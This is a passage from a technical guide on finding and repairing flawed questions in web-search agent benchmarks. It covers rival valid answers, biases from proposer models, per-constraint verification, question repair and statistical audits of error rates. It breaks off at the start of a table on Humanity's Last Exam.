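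The same problem affects repeated runs of one model. Zhao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16 times on each LoHoSearch question, and the share it solved at least once rose from 9.3% after one run to 38.3% after 16. If every question had the same 9.3% chance of being solved on each run, the share after 16 runs would have been 79%. The results would fit a model that solves 39% of the questions about 24% of the time and never solves the rest. Under that pattern, further runs would add almost nothing. These figures measure how often the model found the reference answer, but there is little reason to expect rival answers to follow a different pattern.

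Suppose that a model can never find half of all rivals, but finds each of the others in 10% of its runs. The average chance per run is still 5%. With 32 runs of this one model, the team will miss 52% of rivals, instead of the 19% it would miss if every rival had a 5% chance of being found in each run.

Now suppose the team divides the 32 runs among four such models. If each model's blind spots are independent of the others', the team will miss only 26% of rivals. If all four have the same blind spots, it will still miss 52%. Using several models therefore helps only to the extent that they miss different rivals.

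Models can share blind spots partly because agents often search for things they have already come up with. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in agents' queries on BrowseComp questions came from. For every model tested, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in the search results. Models trained on much of the same text will tend to produce the same famous candidates, and none may search for an obscure one.

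Agents can also ignore a useful page after finding it. When the same agents retrieved evidence that supported the answer, they used it within the next three rounds only 24.7% (GLM-5.1) to 32.2% (DeepSeek V3.2) of the time. An agent may therefore open a page that names a rival answer and still not propose it.

Agents can also miss answers because of limits in their tools. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), which used agents to settle questions about real events, reports that in January 2026 most agents struggled with information behind forms and search bars, content that loads only after a click, and specific values in long PDF files. Agents could therefore miss a second correct answer to the email marketing question if another flaw with the same severity score appeared only in a vulnerability database that has to be searched through a form.

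Proposers that use the same search engine will all miss pages outside its index. In CMASS, the auditor and the hunter both search the corpus with BM25, so they may miss a rival answer whose page describes the facts in different words. Rephrasing the query and following leads from the web should help. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues suggest that stronger retrieval methods could find more evidence.

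Voting among agents doesn't solve this problem. In the forecasting study, three Gemini 3 Pro agents disagreed on only 131 of 1,499 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 served as the tiebreaker on these and overruled the Gemini majority 26% of the time. But when all three Gemini agents made the same mistake, the question never went to the tiebreaker. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* acknowledges that voting cannot entirely remove errors that models share.

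There is also some evidence that adding a different model can uncover documents that the others miss. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues pooled the documents retrieved by GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B to find supporting evidence that their earlier searches had missed. The pool added 3,456 relevant documents, including duplicates. Of these, 86% were found by only one of the three models, and 2% by all three. The overlap across all relevant documents would be higher, because the earlier searches had already collected the most obvious ones.

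A team can encourage such differences by varying the proposers' search engines, languages or starting constraints as well as their models. For the television question, one agent could begin with actresses who started in 1993, another with husbands from Huzhou, and a third with performers at the Gala. This should reduce the overlap in their searches, though it won't help them find a rival answer that has no accessible page.

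### The advantage for systems used as proposers

Using an AI system to propose rival answers can raise its later score on the benchmark. When it gives a valid rival answer, the team removes the question, so the system no longer loses a point for that answer. A system that wasn't used this way may give different valid answers, and the questions with those answers are more likely to stay in the benchmark and lower its score.

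Suppose two equally good systems, A and B, answer 400 draft questions. Of these, 320 have one valid answer, and each system gets half of them right. The other 80 have a second valid answer, and each system gives the reference answer on 20, the second answer on 20 and an invalid answer on 40. Graded against the reference answers, both systems score 45%.

The team uses only A as a proposer and removes the 20 questions on which A gave the rival answer. If A repeats its answers, it now scores 180 out of 380, or 47.4%. B loses a point for each removed question on which it had matched the reference answer. If B's choices are independent of A's, there are five such questions, so B scores 175 out of 380, or 46.1%. A now leads by 1.3 percentage points, although the two systems are equally good.

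The advantage depends on A repeating its choices. If A picked randomly between the reference and the rival each time, its earlier answers would not predict its later ones, and neither system would benefit more than the other. Real systems are probably somewhere between random and fully consistent. Models closely related to a proposer may benefit too, because they are likely to prefer many of the same answers.

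Removing 115 of BrowseComp-ZH's 404 draft questions could have raised the score of Deep Research, one of the proposers, by at most 12.2 points. Deep Research scored 42.9% on the final 289 questions, which is about 124 correct answers. If it had matched the reference answer on none of the removed questions, it would have scored 30.7% on all 404 drafts.

This is a bound rather than a measured effect, because other proposers may have supplied many of the rivals, and Deep Research may have given the reference answer on some of the removed questions. If it had matched the reference on all 115, its earlier score would have been 59.2%, and removing them would have lowered its score. Zhou and colleagues do not report which system proposed each rival. They chose the proposers by their performance on the 404 drafts, so publishing those scores would help show how much each system gained.

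LiveBrowseComp has the same overlap, since all four of its proposers are among the 11 models it later scored. The proposers scored between 28.0% and 38.3%, all below the four best models. The advantage was too small to put them on top, but it may have changed the order of models with similar scores.

A related bias affects how CMASS measures search quality. The documents that the three tested models retrieved helped determine which documents count as relevant. Unjudged documents count as irrelevant, so a new system gets no credit for finding them, even if they are equally useful. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the three models over new retrievers. Qwen alone found 1,353 of the 3,456 documents that the pool added.

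The proposers would still have an advantage if the team accepted confirmed rivals as correct instead of removing the questions, because the list of accepted answers would include more of the rivals they tend to find. A better remedy is to use proposers that the benchmark won't score, preferably from different model families. That may be impractical if the strongest search agents are also the ones the team most wants to test. In that case, the team can check every scored system's non-reference answers in the same way before publishing the results. At a minimum, it should name the proposers and mark their scores so readers can treat a narrow lead with caution.

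## Judging the proposed answers and repairing the question

After the proposers finish, a team needs a reliable way to find the few real rivals among their answers. One clear failure rules out a candidate, so it makes sense to check each constraint separately rather than ask whether the candidate seems to fit.

### Checking one constraint at a time

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, set out a way to do this with a language model. (They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who built LoHoSearch.) They designed FineVerify to help a search agent choose among its own answers, but the same steps work for checking a benchmark:

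1. The model splits the question into statements that a correct answer must satisfy. It does this once, so every candidate faces the same list.
2. For each candidate, the model looks for evidence on each statement and marks it "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". The first two marks require evidence that explicitly confirms or refutes the statement. Everything else is "not found".
3. The candidate's score is the number of supported statements divided by the total.

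A candidate that scores 1 meets every constraint, as far as the evidence shows. If it is not the reference answer or another name for it, it is probably a rival.

BrowseComp questions split into about 13 statements on average, so checking four candidates for one question takes about 52 judgments. DeepSearchQA questions split into about three.

An error in splitting the question into statements affects every candidate. Human reviewers checked 30 splits from each of two models and found that all of GPT-5-mini's and 29 of Gemini 3 Flash's were faithful to the question. In the faulty split, Gemini turned "nominated twice for a writing award in the 1990s" into one nomination for a writing award and another for "a second writing award". An author nominated twice for the same award could fail the second statement, so a verifier might reject another correct answer.

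Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues avoid losing constraints by having their auditor mark each one as a separate stretch of the question's own text. One BrowseComp question, whose reference answer is Edward Winslow, has seven such stretches. In one review, the evidence fully covered four and partly covered three. One of the three required a woman featured in a magazine to be the great-aunt of its editor. The evidence showed that Hannah Breece was the great-aunt of Jane Jacobs, who prepared Breece's memoir. Nothing showed that Jacobs had edited the magazine, which someone reading quickly could easily have missed.

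A program in the same pipeline checks that each quotation appears in its cited document. An agent must still read the passage in context, because the name may belong to someone else or the fact may be about the wrong year.

### A worked task sheet

The annotation guide in *LiveBrowseComp* includes the task sheet for the short-film question, whose reference answer is *Where do I go from Here?* The sheet gives verifiers three pages of evidence, which cover the constraints as follows.

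| Constraint | Evidence for the reference answer |
|---|---|
| One production company takes its name from a 1970s budgeting method that starts each cycle from zero | The company's own website |
| The other has a five-letter name that stands for independent projects in film or music | A page about independent films |
| The film explores diaspora and the search for home | The same page |
| One artist is both director and lead actor | The same page |

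The third page is the film's entry in a film database, which gives its release date and genres.

In Part A of the sheet, the verifier visits each page, confirms that it supports the claimed fact, and checks that the clues lead logically to the answer. In Part B, the verifier searches the web for every candidate that differs from the reference answer and tests it against every constraint. The example has three such candidates, *Zero Based*, *Homecoming* and *The Diaspora Project*, and each poses a different problem.

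*Zero Based* looks like the name of the production company. If it is only that, it fails because the question asks for a film. Many films are titled *Homecoming*, so the verifier must work out which one the model meant or check all those that might fit. Production credits are the quickest test, because a film made by other companies fails whatever its theme. The model may have invented the title *The Diaspora Project*. If no source records such a film, the verifier has nothing to check against the constraints and cannot strictly show that the answer fails any of them.

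Three verifiers complete the sheet without knowing who the others are, and a fourth compares their results. In the published example, two pass the question and the third fails it because the production company's page returns an error, leaving the claim about its name unconfirmed. The fourth verifier must try the page again, look for another source if the page still fails to load, and make a final ruling. A majority vote would have passed the question without anyone finding out whether the evidence still existed.

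This arrangement works best when the verifiers disagree. If all three accept the same weak evidence, the fourth will see no reason in their sheets to look further. The form also records only a single pass or fail for the whole question. A grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each constraint would show why each candidate failed and which constraints nobody had checked.

### How often model verifiers are right

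Zhao, Chen and colleagues had people review a small sample of FineVerify's judgments on BrowseComp questions. The sample included five correct and five wrong candidate answers for each model, and the reviewers compared every judgment with the evidence the model had retrieved.

| | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments reviewed | 118 | 148 |
| Judgments that people agreed with | 114 (96.6%) | 142 (95.9%) |
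| Correct candidates: "supported" marks | 55 of 58 (94.8%) | 63 of 65 (96.9%) |
| Wrong candidates: "supported" marks | 26 of 60 (43.3%) | 67 of 83 (80.7%) |

The two models look almost equally reliable, but Gemini more often missed checks that could have exposed a wrong candidate, which matters for finding rivals. On wrong candidates, Gemini marked 16 checks as something other than "supported", and the reviewers found four more that it should have marked that way, so it missed 4 of 20 (20%). GPT-5-mini missed 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are rough because each model had only five wrong candidates.

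A verifier passes a wrong candidate only if it misses every constraint the candidate fails. Gemini's wrong candidates had an average of four unsupported constraints each. If the verifier misses each of the four 20% of the time, independently, it will pass the candidate only about 0.2% of the time. But if a candidate fails just one constraint, the verifier will pass it 20% of the time.

Models can also fail to recognise a true rival. GPT-5-mini marked 5.2% of the checks on correct candidates as "not found", although the reviewers judged that the evidence supported them. At that rate, a true rival to a question with 13 constraints would get full marks only about 50% of the time, or about 67% at Gemini's rate, again assuming independent errors. A team that looks only at perfect scores could overlook many rivals. With GPT-5-mini, also reviewing candidates that have a single "not found" and no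 contradictions would raise the share of rivals that people see from about 50% to about 86%.

Agreement was similar in a related test. *KnowGPO* (2026), which describes a method for training search agents, uses a model to judge which of a question's constraints an agent has found evidence for so far. The paper compares five models on 200 search records that people had labelled. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, matching 94.7% of the human judgments. Weaker models tended to focus on the latest search result and miss important evidence from earlier steps. A verifier that did this would mark too many constraints "not found" when the evidence is spread over several pages.

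Checking on the live web can also fail because a page doesn't show the needed data when it first loads. One question that Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested depends on which countries had the most mammography machines per million people in 2023. The relevant OECD page opens with 2022 figures, and a visitor must click a control to see those for 2023. The page's address stays the same, so a model that reads only the page as first loaded misses the 2023 figures. FineVerify marked the constraint "not found" for Finland, the correct answer.

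With error rates like these, models are better suited to sorting candidates than to making the final decision. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues used FineVerify to look for faults in BrowseComp questions, two of the researchers inspected each flagged case and counted a fault only if both agreed.

### Why near misses are persuasive

Proposers search for things that match the question, so even their wrong answers usually meet several constraints. Suppose a verifier picks three constraints at random and accepts any candidate that meets all three. Among Gemini's wrong candidates, 80.7% of marks were "supported". If a wrong candidate meets each constraint with that probability, the verifier will accept it about 53% of the time. With GPT-5-mini's share of 43.3%, the verifier will accept it about 8% of the time.

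Verifiers are unlikely to choose constraints at random. Proposers naturally write most about the constraints that their answer meets, which are also the easiest to confirm. In the television example, another drama with the same male lead and first female lead as *Love of Parents* quickly passes two of the three checks. A verifier may then be inclined to treat a missing date for the second female lead as a gap in the records. It is safer to start with the constraints that the proposer said least about, or those that the fewest candidates can meet.

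A single overall rating is more prone to this effect than separate marks. Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared FineVerify with a method in which the model gives each candidate one confidence score. When at least one of the four candidates was correct, GPT-5-mini chose a correct one 90.7% of the time with separate marks and 87.1% with one score. For Gemini, the figures were 94.1% and 92.0%. The gain is modest, but a human reviewer can also see from separate marks which constraint to recheck.

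### When the evidence settles nothing

Some candidates have no contradictions but at least one "not found". For example, a drama might have the right two leads, but no source gives the year its second female lead entered show business. The verifier can neither confirm this drama as a rival nor exclude it.

An agent choosing an answer can reasonably count missing evidence against a candidate. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues instead treated "not found" as equal to "supported", GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp questions fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above the 49.5% it achieved with a single attempt. Missing evidence is a much weaker reason for a benchmark team to dismiss an unresolved candidate, because doing so means deciding that the question is sound.

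Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues do not count a failed search for or against a candidate. In CMASS, any plausible candidate blocks the question until evidence shows that it fails a constraint. *LiveBrowseComp* removes a question only if another answer passes every constraint, so a question with an unresolved candidate can stay.

Correcting a reference answer only when it is proven wrong can leave many doubtful questions in a benchmark. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark on long documents, there were about 95 questions where a capable system disagreed with the reference answer but the reviewers could not prove the reference wrong. They left these questions unchanged and documented them, so users can at least calculate scores with and without them.

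The better rule depends on how many unresolved candidates are true rivals. Suppose 240 of a benchmark's 300 questions are sound and the other 60 have one unresolved candidate each.

| Unresolved candidates that are rivals | Sound questions lost by blocking all 60 | Bad questions kept by allowing all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 6 (2% of 300) |
| 50% | 30 | 30 (10% of 300) |

If a share *q* of the unresolved candidates are rivals, blocking is worthwhile when

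*q* × (cost of keeping a bad question) > (1 − *q*) × (cost of losing a sound one).

A team that considers one bad question as harmful as losing nine sound ones should block when *q* is above 10%. It can estimate *q* by investigating a random sample of unresolved candidates until each is resolved.

Blocking takes a lot of work because excluding candidates also requires evidence. In the CMASS questions that ask for a set or a calculation over a set, about 35% of the reasoning steps the team kept show that something does not qualify. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also acknowledge that a question can fail because their search missed evidence in the corpus.

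The rule also needs a definition of "plausible". Otherwise, an invented title (*The Diaspora Project* might be one) could block a sound question forever, because no source would contradict it. A reasonable minimum is that some source confirms that the candidate exists and meets at least one of the rarer constraints.

The verifier can easily exclude many unresolved candidates by checking a different constraint, since one contradiction is enough. Absence from a complete list can also be a contradiction. For example, if the full programme of the relevant Spring Festival Gala doesn't include an actor, that actor didn't perform. If neither approach works, the writer can add a constraint that the candidate clearly fails.

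### Reject, narrow or accept more answers

Once a verifier confirms a rival, the team can reject the question or change what counts as a correct answer.

| Remedy | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the question | New drafts are cheap, or no documented fact separates the answers | The team discards work that a small change could save |
| Add a constraint | A documented fact excludes every known rival | Other rivals remain, or the new clue makes the question easy |
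| Accept several listed answers | There are few valid answers and the team has probably found them all | An answer missing from the list still gets no credit |
| Ask for the complete set | A full list of valid answers is available | The reference list omits a member |

BrowseComp-ZH and LiveBrowseComp reject the question. This costs drafts, but it cannot introduce a new fault, as the other remedies can.

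A good added constraint rules out the other answers without giving away the intended one. One HotpotQA question asked which award went to the physicist who identified the Rabi cycle, and the reference answer was the Nobel Prize. Isidor Rabi received several awards, so Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues limited the question to awards he received after 1942 and before 1948. Changing a single word can also be enough. Another question asked how many of Louisa May Alcott's siblings also had Anna Alcott Pratt as a sibling, and the reference answer was 2. The audit found a brother who had lived for only two days, and changing "siblings" to "sisters" excluded him and kept the answer at 2.

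One way to repair a question with several correct answers is to accept all of them and leave the wording unchanged. Zhao, Chen and colleagues did this for six of the ten BrowseComp questions they repaired, and reworded the other four. One of the six asks which team an esports player had previously been on. The original reference answer was Jin Air Green Wings, but he had also played for Ever8 Winners and a team listed as Seoul, so they now accept any of the three. Another asks for a book about an addictive substance made from a flower. The book's author had written two that fit, one about opium and the other about laudanum and morphine.

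In three of the six, the added answers are only different names for the same person or place. A grader might have accepted some of these anyway, but listing them removes the doubt. Listing them can also make grading too lenient. One question asks for the first name of Muhammad Sadiq Malkani, and its accepted answers now include "M.", so an agent can get full credit for an initial.

Each extra accepted answer also gives agents another way to succeed. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of reaching each of three valid answers, its chance of reaching at least one is 27%. Agents may also hedge by listing several possibilities, so the grading rules should state whether an agent must commit to one answer. *DeepSearchQA* treats more than one answer to a single-answer question as a failure, even if the correct one is among them.

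### Limits on repairs

If a team can change anything in a question, it may end up with a different and easier one. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore limit the changes allowed for each of their four source benchmarks. The agent must search again for the missing evidence before it rewrites anything. If that search fails, the agent may make only the smallest permitted change that solves the problem.

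The agent may add evidence to BrowseComp questions that passed the initial evidence stage, but it may not reword them. For questions that narrowly failed that stage, it may correct or remove a clue, adjust a range, or add one qualifier backed by evidence. It must keep the original answer unless the answer contains a typing error. The agent may change more in DeepSearchQA questions. It may remove a clause that names a source, add a qualifier, or adjust a year or threshold. It may also replace the answer with a recalculated one if the new answer passes the full completeness check.

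The finished release includes 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 71 from DeepSearchQA.

| Outcome | BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37 | 31 |
| Reworded | 15 | 9 |
| Constraint removed | 10 | 13 |
| Narrowed | 17 | 12 |
| Answer changed | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 71 |

Of the 80 BrowseComp questions, 43 needed a change. Some edits correct faults in a question, while others adapt it to a corpus that lacks the evidence for it, so 43 is not a count of ambiguous questions. One clue wrongly called a former prime minister of Vanuatu a "head of state", although a prime minister is the head of government. In contrast, a DeepSearchQA question about gasoline prices from 2020 to 2023 had to stop at 2022 because the table in the corpus ended in April 2023.

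The 80 questions are also unusual because they passed every check. The release leaves out about nine in ten of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus.

### Why an edit restarts the checks

Every repaired question in CMASS goes back to the start of the audit, then through the search for rival answers and human review again, because a reviewer's approval covers only the wording they saw.

Even a small edit can require new checks. If the team adds a constraint, it needs evidence that the reference answer meets the new constraint. Rivals that nobody has found yet may also meet it. Adding a constraint cannot create a new rival, because any answer that meets the longer list also met the shorter one, so candidates the team has already excluded stay excluded.

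A new constraint can also make the question easier to answer by searching. If the writer narrows the television question by giving the exact number of episodes and the year of first broadcast, a solver may find the drama in a database without looking up any of the actors. Correcting a false clue can have a similar effect. Someone who searched for Vanuatu's heads of state would have looked through the wrong list, but the corrected question leads straight to the right one. The keyword screen, the timed trial and the model trials must therefore be repeated on the new wording.

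Removing or loosening a constraint is riskier, because it can bring back candidates the team had excluded. In the earlier illustration, the television question had an expected 0.17 rivals. Removing the Gala clue, which 1 drama in 20 met, would raise that number to about 3.3.

One of the repairs by Zhao, Chen and colleagues shows the same risk. A question about a mosque required an interior of more than 400,000 square feet, but sources disagreed about the size of the mosque given as the reference answer, and one put it at about 248,000. The revised question requires more than 200,000 square feet. It also describes a nearby hospital as founded before 1930 rather than after it. Mosques between 200,000 and 400,000 square feet now meet the size constraint, and different mosques meet the hospital constraint, so any earlier decision to exclude a candidate for either reason no longer holds.

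A grid of candidates and constraints would show which decisions to revisit when the team changes a constraint. However, verifiers often stop checking a candidate at the first contradiction, so the grid may have no results for the other constraints. The team must then check those constraints before it can exclude the candidate again.

Some constraints are safer to remove than others. The CMASS auditor labels a reasoning step "required" if the answer would become ambiguous without it, and "confirmatory" if it only supports an answer that the other steps already identify. About 70% of the steps in the BrowseComp questions are required. A confirmatory label depends on the candidates known at the time, so a later search may find another candidate that only the confirmatory constraint excluded.

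### Asking for the complete set

Most of the 900 questions in *DeepSearchQA* ask for a set of answers. Its scoring uses *precision*, the share of an agent's answers that are in the reference set, and *recall*, the share of the reference set that the agent found. The main score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that gives five answers, three of them from a reference set of four, has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of about 67%. A stricter measure counts a response as correct only if it matches the reference set exactly.

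This format removes the problem of rival answers, but showing that a reference set is complete is as open-ended as showing that a question has only one answer. Suppose a question has five valid answers, but the reference set contains only four. An agent that finds all five gets a precision of 80% and an F1 of 89%, and fails under strict scoring, while an agent that finds only the four in the reference set scores 100%.

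*DeepSearchQA* classes a response as hedging if it includes the whole reference set plus something extra. The Gemini Deep Research agent, which led the published results, had 10.3% of its responses in this category. Some of these could be complete answers to questions whose reference sets are incomplete. If omissions are the only fault in the reference sets, at most 10.3% of the agent's responses could have lost credit this way.

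More lenient scoring may not help when the reference set omits a valid answer. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also report scores where they count a response as correct if it gives only part of the reference set, provided it adds nothing outside it. This raised the score of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, from 38.0% to 53.5%, and that of GPT-6.1 Sol from 90.1% to 93.0%. But an agent that includes a valid answer missing from the reference set still fails, because the grader counts that answer as wrong.

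To check its reference sets, the DeepSearchQA team had three reviewers research each question without seeing the expected answer. If a reviewer's result differed from the expected answer, the team decided whether to correct the answer, overrule the reviewer, or discard the question as ambiguous. Some omissions can survive such a check. The set of basketball players that left out Sasha Vezenkov came from this benchmark, although the unclear phrase "in a season" was at fault in that case.

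The strongest evidence of completeness is a document that lists every member or states how many there are. CMASS accepts either this or a fixed group of possible members, if the auditor has checked them all. Otherwise, the auditor searches until no plausible candidate remains unresolved. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues describe this as a best-effort judgment, not proof.

*Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark that asks agents to fill in whole tables, instead uses a second agent to list the members again from the question alone. The table is kept only if the two lists agree closely enough. A separate pass looks up each member's details again and drops any column that doesn't match. The author calls the agreement a proxy for completeness.

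Two independent lists also allow an estimate of how many members both missed, using a method ecologists developed to count animals. If the lists have *a* and *b* correct members, with *c* in common, the estimated size of the full set is *a* × *b* / *c*. Lists of 20 and 18 members with 15 in common give an estimate of 24. Together they contain 23 different members, so about one is probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if both agents tend to overlook the same obscure members.

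## Measuring the errors left in a finished benchmark

Some flawed questions pass every check before publication. Anyone with the questions and reference answers can find out how many by auditing the finished benchmark.

### How an audit works

An audit meant to estimate a benchmark's error rate has to start with a random sample of its questions. Questions that every model fails are a good place to look for errors, but their error rate is a poor guide to the rate in the rest of the benchmark. If about 5% of the questions are flawed, a sample of 200 gives an estimate accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Halving that margin takes about 800 questions.

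The auditors then run search agents several times on each sampled question, keep every answer, and check the evidence for each constraint. They can use the results to decide where to look for errors.

| | Evidence supports every constraint | Evidence is missing or contradicts a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the reference | No sign of an error | The question may contain a false clue |
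| Answer differs from the reference | The answer may be a rival, or the reference may be wrong | The agent probably made a mistake |

Inspecting only the questions where an agent's answer disagrees with the reference answer misses false clues. An agent can often reach the reference answer from the other clues, and once the grader has marked it correct, nobody has a reason to check the question again.

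People then have to confirm the flagged cases. Zhao, Chen and colleagues showed two reviewers the question, the reference answer, the agent's candidates and the model's checks, and let them search the web. Requiring both reviewers to agree keeps false alarms low, but it misses any error that only one recognised.

Auditors can also give an agent the recorded evidence for the questions it got wrong and ask it to answer again. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did this with the 34 CMASS questions that GPT-6.1 Sol had missed. The model then answered 32 correctly, and human reviewers confirmed that the other two were the model's own errors. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the supporting documents for all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and it answered 93.49% correctly. Annotators reviewed the remaining 54 questions and judged that the documents contained the answers.

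This test shows that an agent can reach the reference answer from the evidence. It is a poor way to find other correct answers, because the documents were chosen to support that one.

### From 1,266 questions to 830

To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it for web pages that supported each clue. A program downloaded the pages, and annotators checked them.

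| Stage | Questions lost | Questions left | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | – | 1,266 | – |
| o3 looks for evidence | 124 | 1,142 | o3 gave badly formatted output, or declined to answer because its confidence was low |
| A program downloads the pages | 137 | 1,005 | At least one page address was invented, or the download failed |
| Annotators check the evidence | 175 | 830 | Mostly, annotators could not complete the evidence with reasonable effort |

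The benchmark lost 436 questions, or 34%, but this is not an error rate. The first 261 were removed before any annotator looked at them, and a question can be sound even if its only supporting page blocks automated downloads.

For each clue, the annotators marked the passage that justified it, then decided whether the clues and evidence together were enough to answer the whole question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours on this, an average of about 24 minutes for each of the 1,005 questions. A question may therefore have failed only because its annotator stopped searching too soon.

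Chen and colleagues also removed 42 questions that depend on distances in Google Maps. An agent could answer these with access to the map, but not from a fixed collection of documents.

Known flaws account for only a small part of the loss. Thirteen questions had ambiguous or multiple answers, like the one about the forum story with three credited authors. Others had a false premise. One asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the reference answer leads to a book whose author only shares a name with the person who did.

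The 13 ambiguous questions are 1.3% of the 1,005 that reached the annotators. The true share was probably higher, because the annotators were checking whether documents supported a given answer and would have noticed a second correct answer only if it appeared in the same documents. The 175 rejected questions may also have a higher error rate, since no page would support a false clue. Researching a random sample of them until each question is settled would show roughly how many were faulty.

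### Ten errors in 200 questions

Zhao, Chen and colleagues audited a random sample of 200 of the questions left after these steps. They used FineVerify, which checks one constraint at a time, and looked for two patterns. In one, the agent gave the reference answer, but FineVerify marked at least one constraint "not found" or "contradicted". In the other, at least two different answers had full support. To find the second pattern, they kept generating and checking answers even after one had passed.

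The reviewers confirmed ten errors, which fall into three groups.

| Type of error | Questions | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| A clue is false | 4 | Corrected the clue and kept the answer |
| Several different answers fit | 3 | Accepted all the answers found |
| One answer has several names | 3 | Accepted all the names found |

One false clue repeats the mistake about the book and the actor. The question asks for the animated film discussed in a 2023 article whose author once received the AIA Henry Adams Medal. The reference answer is *The Little Mermaid*, but the medal went to a different person with the same name. In the corrected question, the article's author shares a name with a recipient of the medal.

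Two other false clues are small slips. According to one question, a man left school a year after he was admitted, but he left after less than a year. Another refers to a rapper's 2020 debut album as a "debut mixtape." The fourth false clue is in the question about the mosque and the nearby hospital.

The questions with several answers include the one about an esports player's previous team, for which the reviewers found three valid answers. All three fit if "previously" means any earlier team, but only one is correct if it means the last team before his transfer. Another question asks for the author of several papers on mushrooms, described by their laboratory methods and conclusions. The reference answer is Jacek Rojowski, but Bożena Muszyńska also meets every constraint.

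The reviewers did not throw out any reference answers, partly because of how the audit worked. Suppose a reference answer is wrong and exactly one other answer is right. A capable agent gives the right answer, which is the only one with full support, so neither of the two patterns appears. To catch such cases, an audit also has to flag any fully supported answer that differs from the reference, even if the reference has no support.

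The ten errors also show the limits of the earlier human check. Chen and colleagues' annotators had marked a supporting passage for every clue in these questions, including the four clues that turned out to be false. An annotator can easily accept a page without noticing that it describes a different person with the same name.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

Ten errors in 200 questions is a rate of 5%, but a different sample might have contained six or fifteen. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the result. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

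( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 200, this becomes (0.0596 ± 0.0317) / 1.0192, or about 2.7% to 9.0%. That is between 23 and 74 flawed questions out of all 830. Without the three questions where only the name varied, the rate is 3.5%, with an interval from 1.7% to 7.0%.

The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample and assumes that the audit caught every error in the 200 questions. If the audit catches a share *d* of the errors, the true rate is the measured rate divided by *d*. If it catches half, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%, with an interval from about 5.5% to 17.9%.

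This audit probably missed some errors. The search for false clues works only if the agent produces the reference answer, which GPT-5-mini did in 49.5% of single attempts. The search for multiple answers requires at least two candidates with perfect scores. With 13 constraints, GPT-5-mini gives a correct answer a perfect score only about half the time, so two correct answers would both get perfect scores about a quarter of the time if the scoring errors are independent. Repeated attempts give the agent more chances to find an answer, but they don't correct scoring errors, because FineVerify checks each distinct answer only once and reuses the result.

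One way to measure how many errors an audit misses is to plant some. Auditors take questions they have researched thoroughly, change a clue or replace the reference answer, and count how many of the altered questions the audit flags. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since a crude change is easier to notice than a mix-up between two people with the same name.

Reviewers can also research some of the unflagged questions by hand. Suppose an audit of 200 questions flags 30, and reviewers confirm errors in 10 of these. They then research 40 of the 170 unflagged questions in depth and find two more errors. This suggests the 170 contain about 8.5 errors, which brings the total to 18.5, or 9% of the sample. If the 40 had contained no errors, the error rate among the unflagged questions could still be as high as 7%.

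The automated part is cheap. Generating four answers per question with GPT-5-mini and checking them with FineVerify cost about $0.44 per BrowseComp-Plus question, or $88 for 200. An audit costs somewhat more because checking can't stop at the first answer that passes. Paying people to confirm the cases and research the unflagged questions will usually be the main expense.

### Wrong answers in other question sets

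CMASS drew on four benchmarks, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues describe ten defects they found in the source questions or their supporting evidence. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they include types of error that the audit of BrowseComp-Plus did not reveal.

One kind of error is a wrong reference answer. A question from Total Recall QA, a benchmark that requires calculations over complete sets, asks how many US states meet two geographical conditions. One condition is that the state's lowest point is at the Atlantic Ocean or in "Mississippi County". The reference answer, 8, includes Kentucky, whose lowest point is on the Mississippi River but in Fulton County. The correct count is 7. Such errors are hard to see because a number doesn't show which members of the set were used to calculate it. An agent may even get the right number from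 the wrong set if two mistakes cancel out.

Another question contains its own answer. It asks for the earliest publication year of certain animated short films but limits them to "1958 comedy films", so an agent can answer it just by reading it carefully.

A HotpotQA question asks how many times Margaret Atwood has been shortlisted for the Booker Prize, without giving a date. The reference answer of five became outdated when *The Testaments* was shortlisted in 2019. Another HotpotQA question contains the phrase "white sector of America", in which "white" should be "what". The answer, "middle America", is still correct, but the typo could send a solver looking for something else.

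Sources may also disagree. A DeepSearchQA question asks for six exoplanets in order of distance, and its reference answer puts one of them 520 light-years away. Documents in the corpus give about 460, 500 or 650. The order is the same whichever figure is right, so the team kept the order and dropped the distances.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely discussed audit of a hard benchmark covers Humanity's Last Exam, an academic exam that was also meant to resist quick searches. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific literature research, published a review of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse examined 321 text-only questions with its agent Crow and independent subject experts, according to *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). The results were roughly as follows.

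| Finding | Share of questions |
|---|---|
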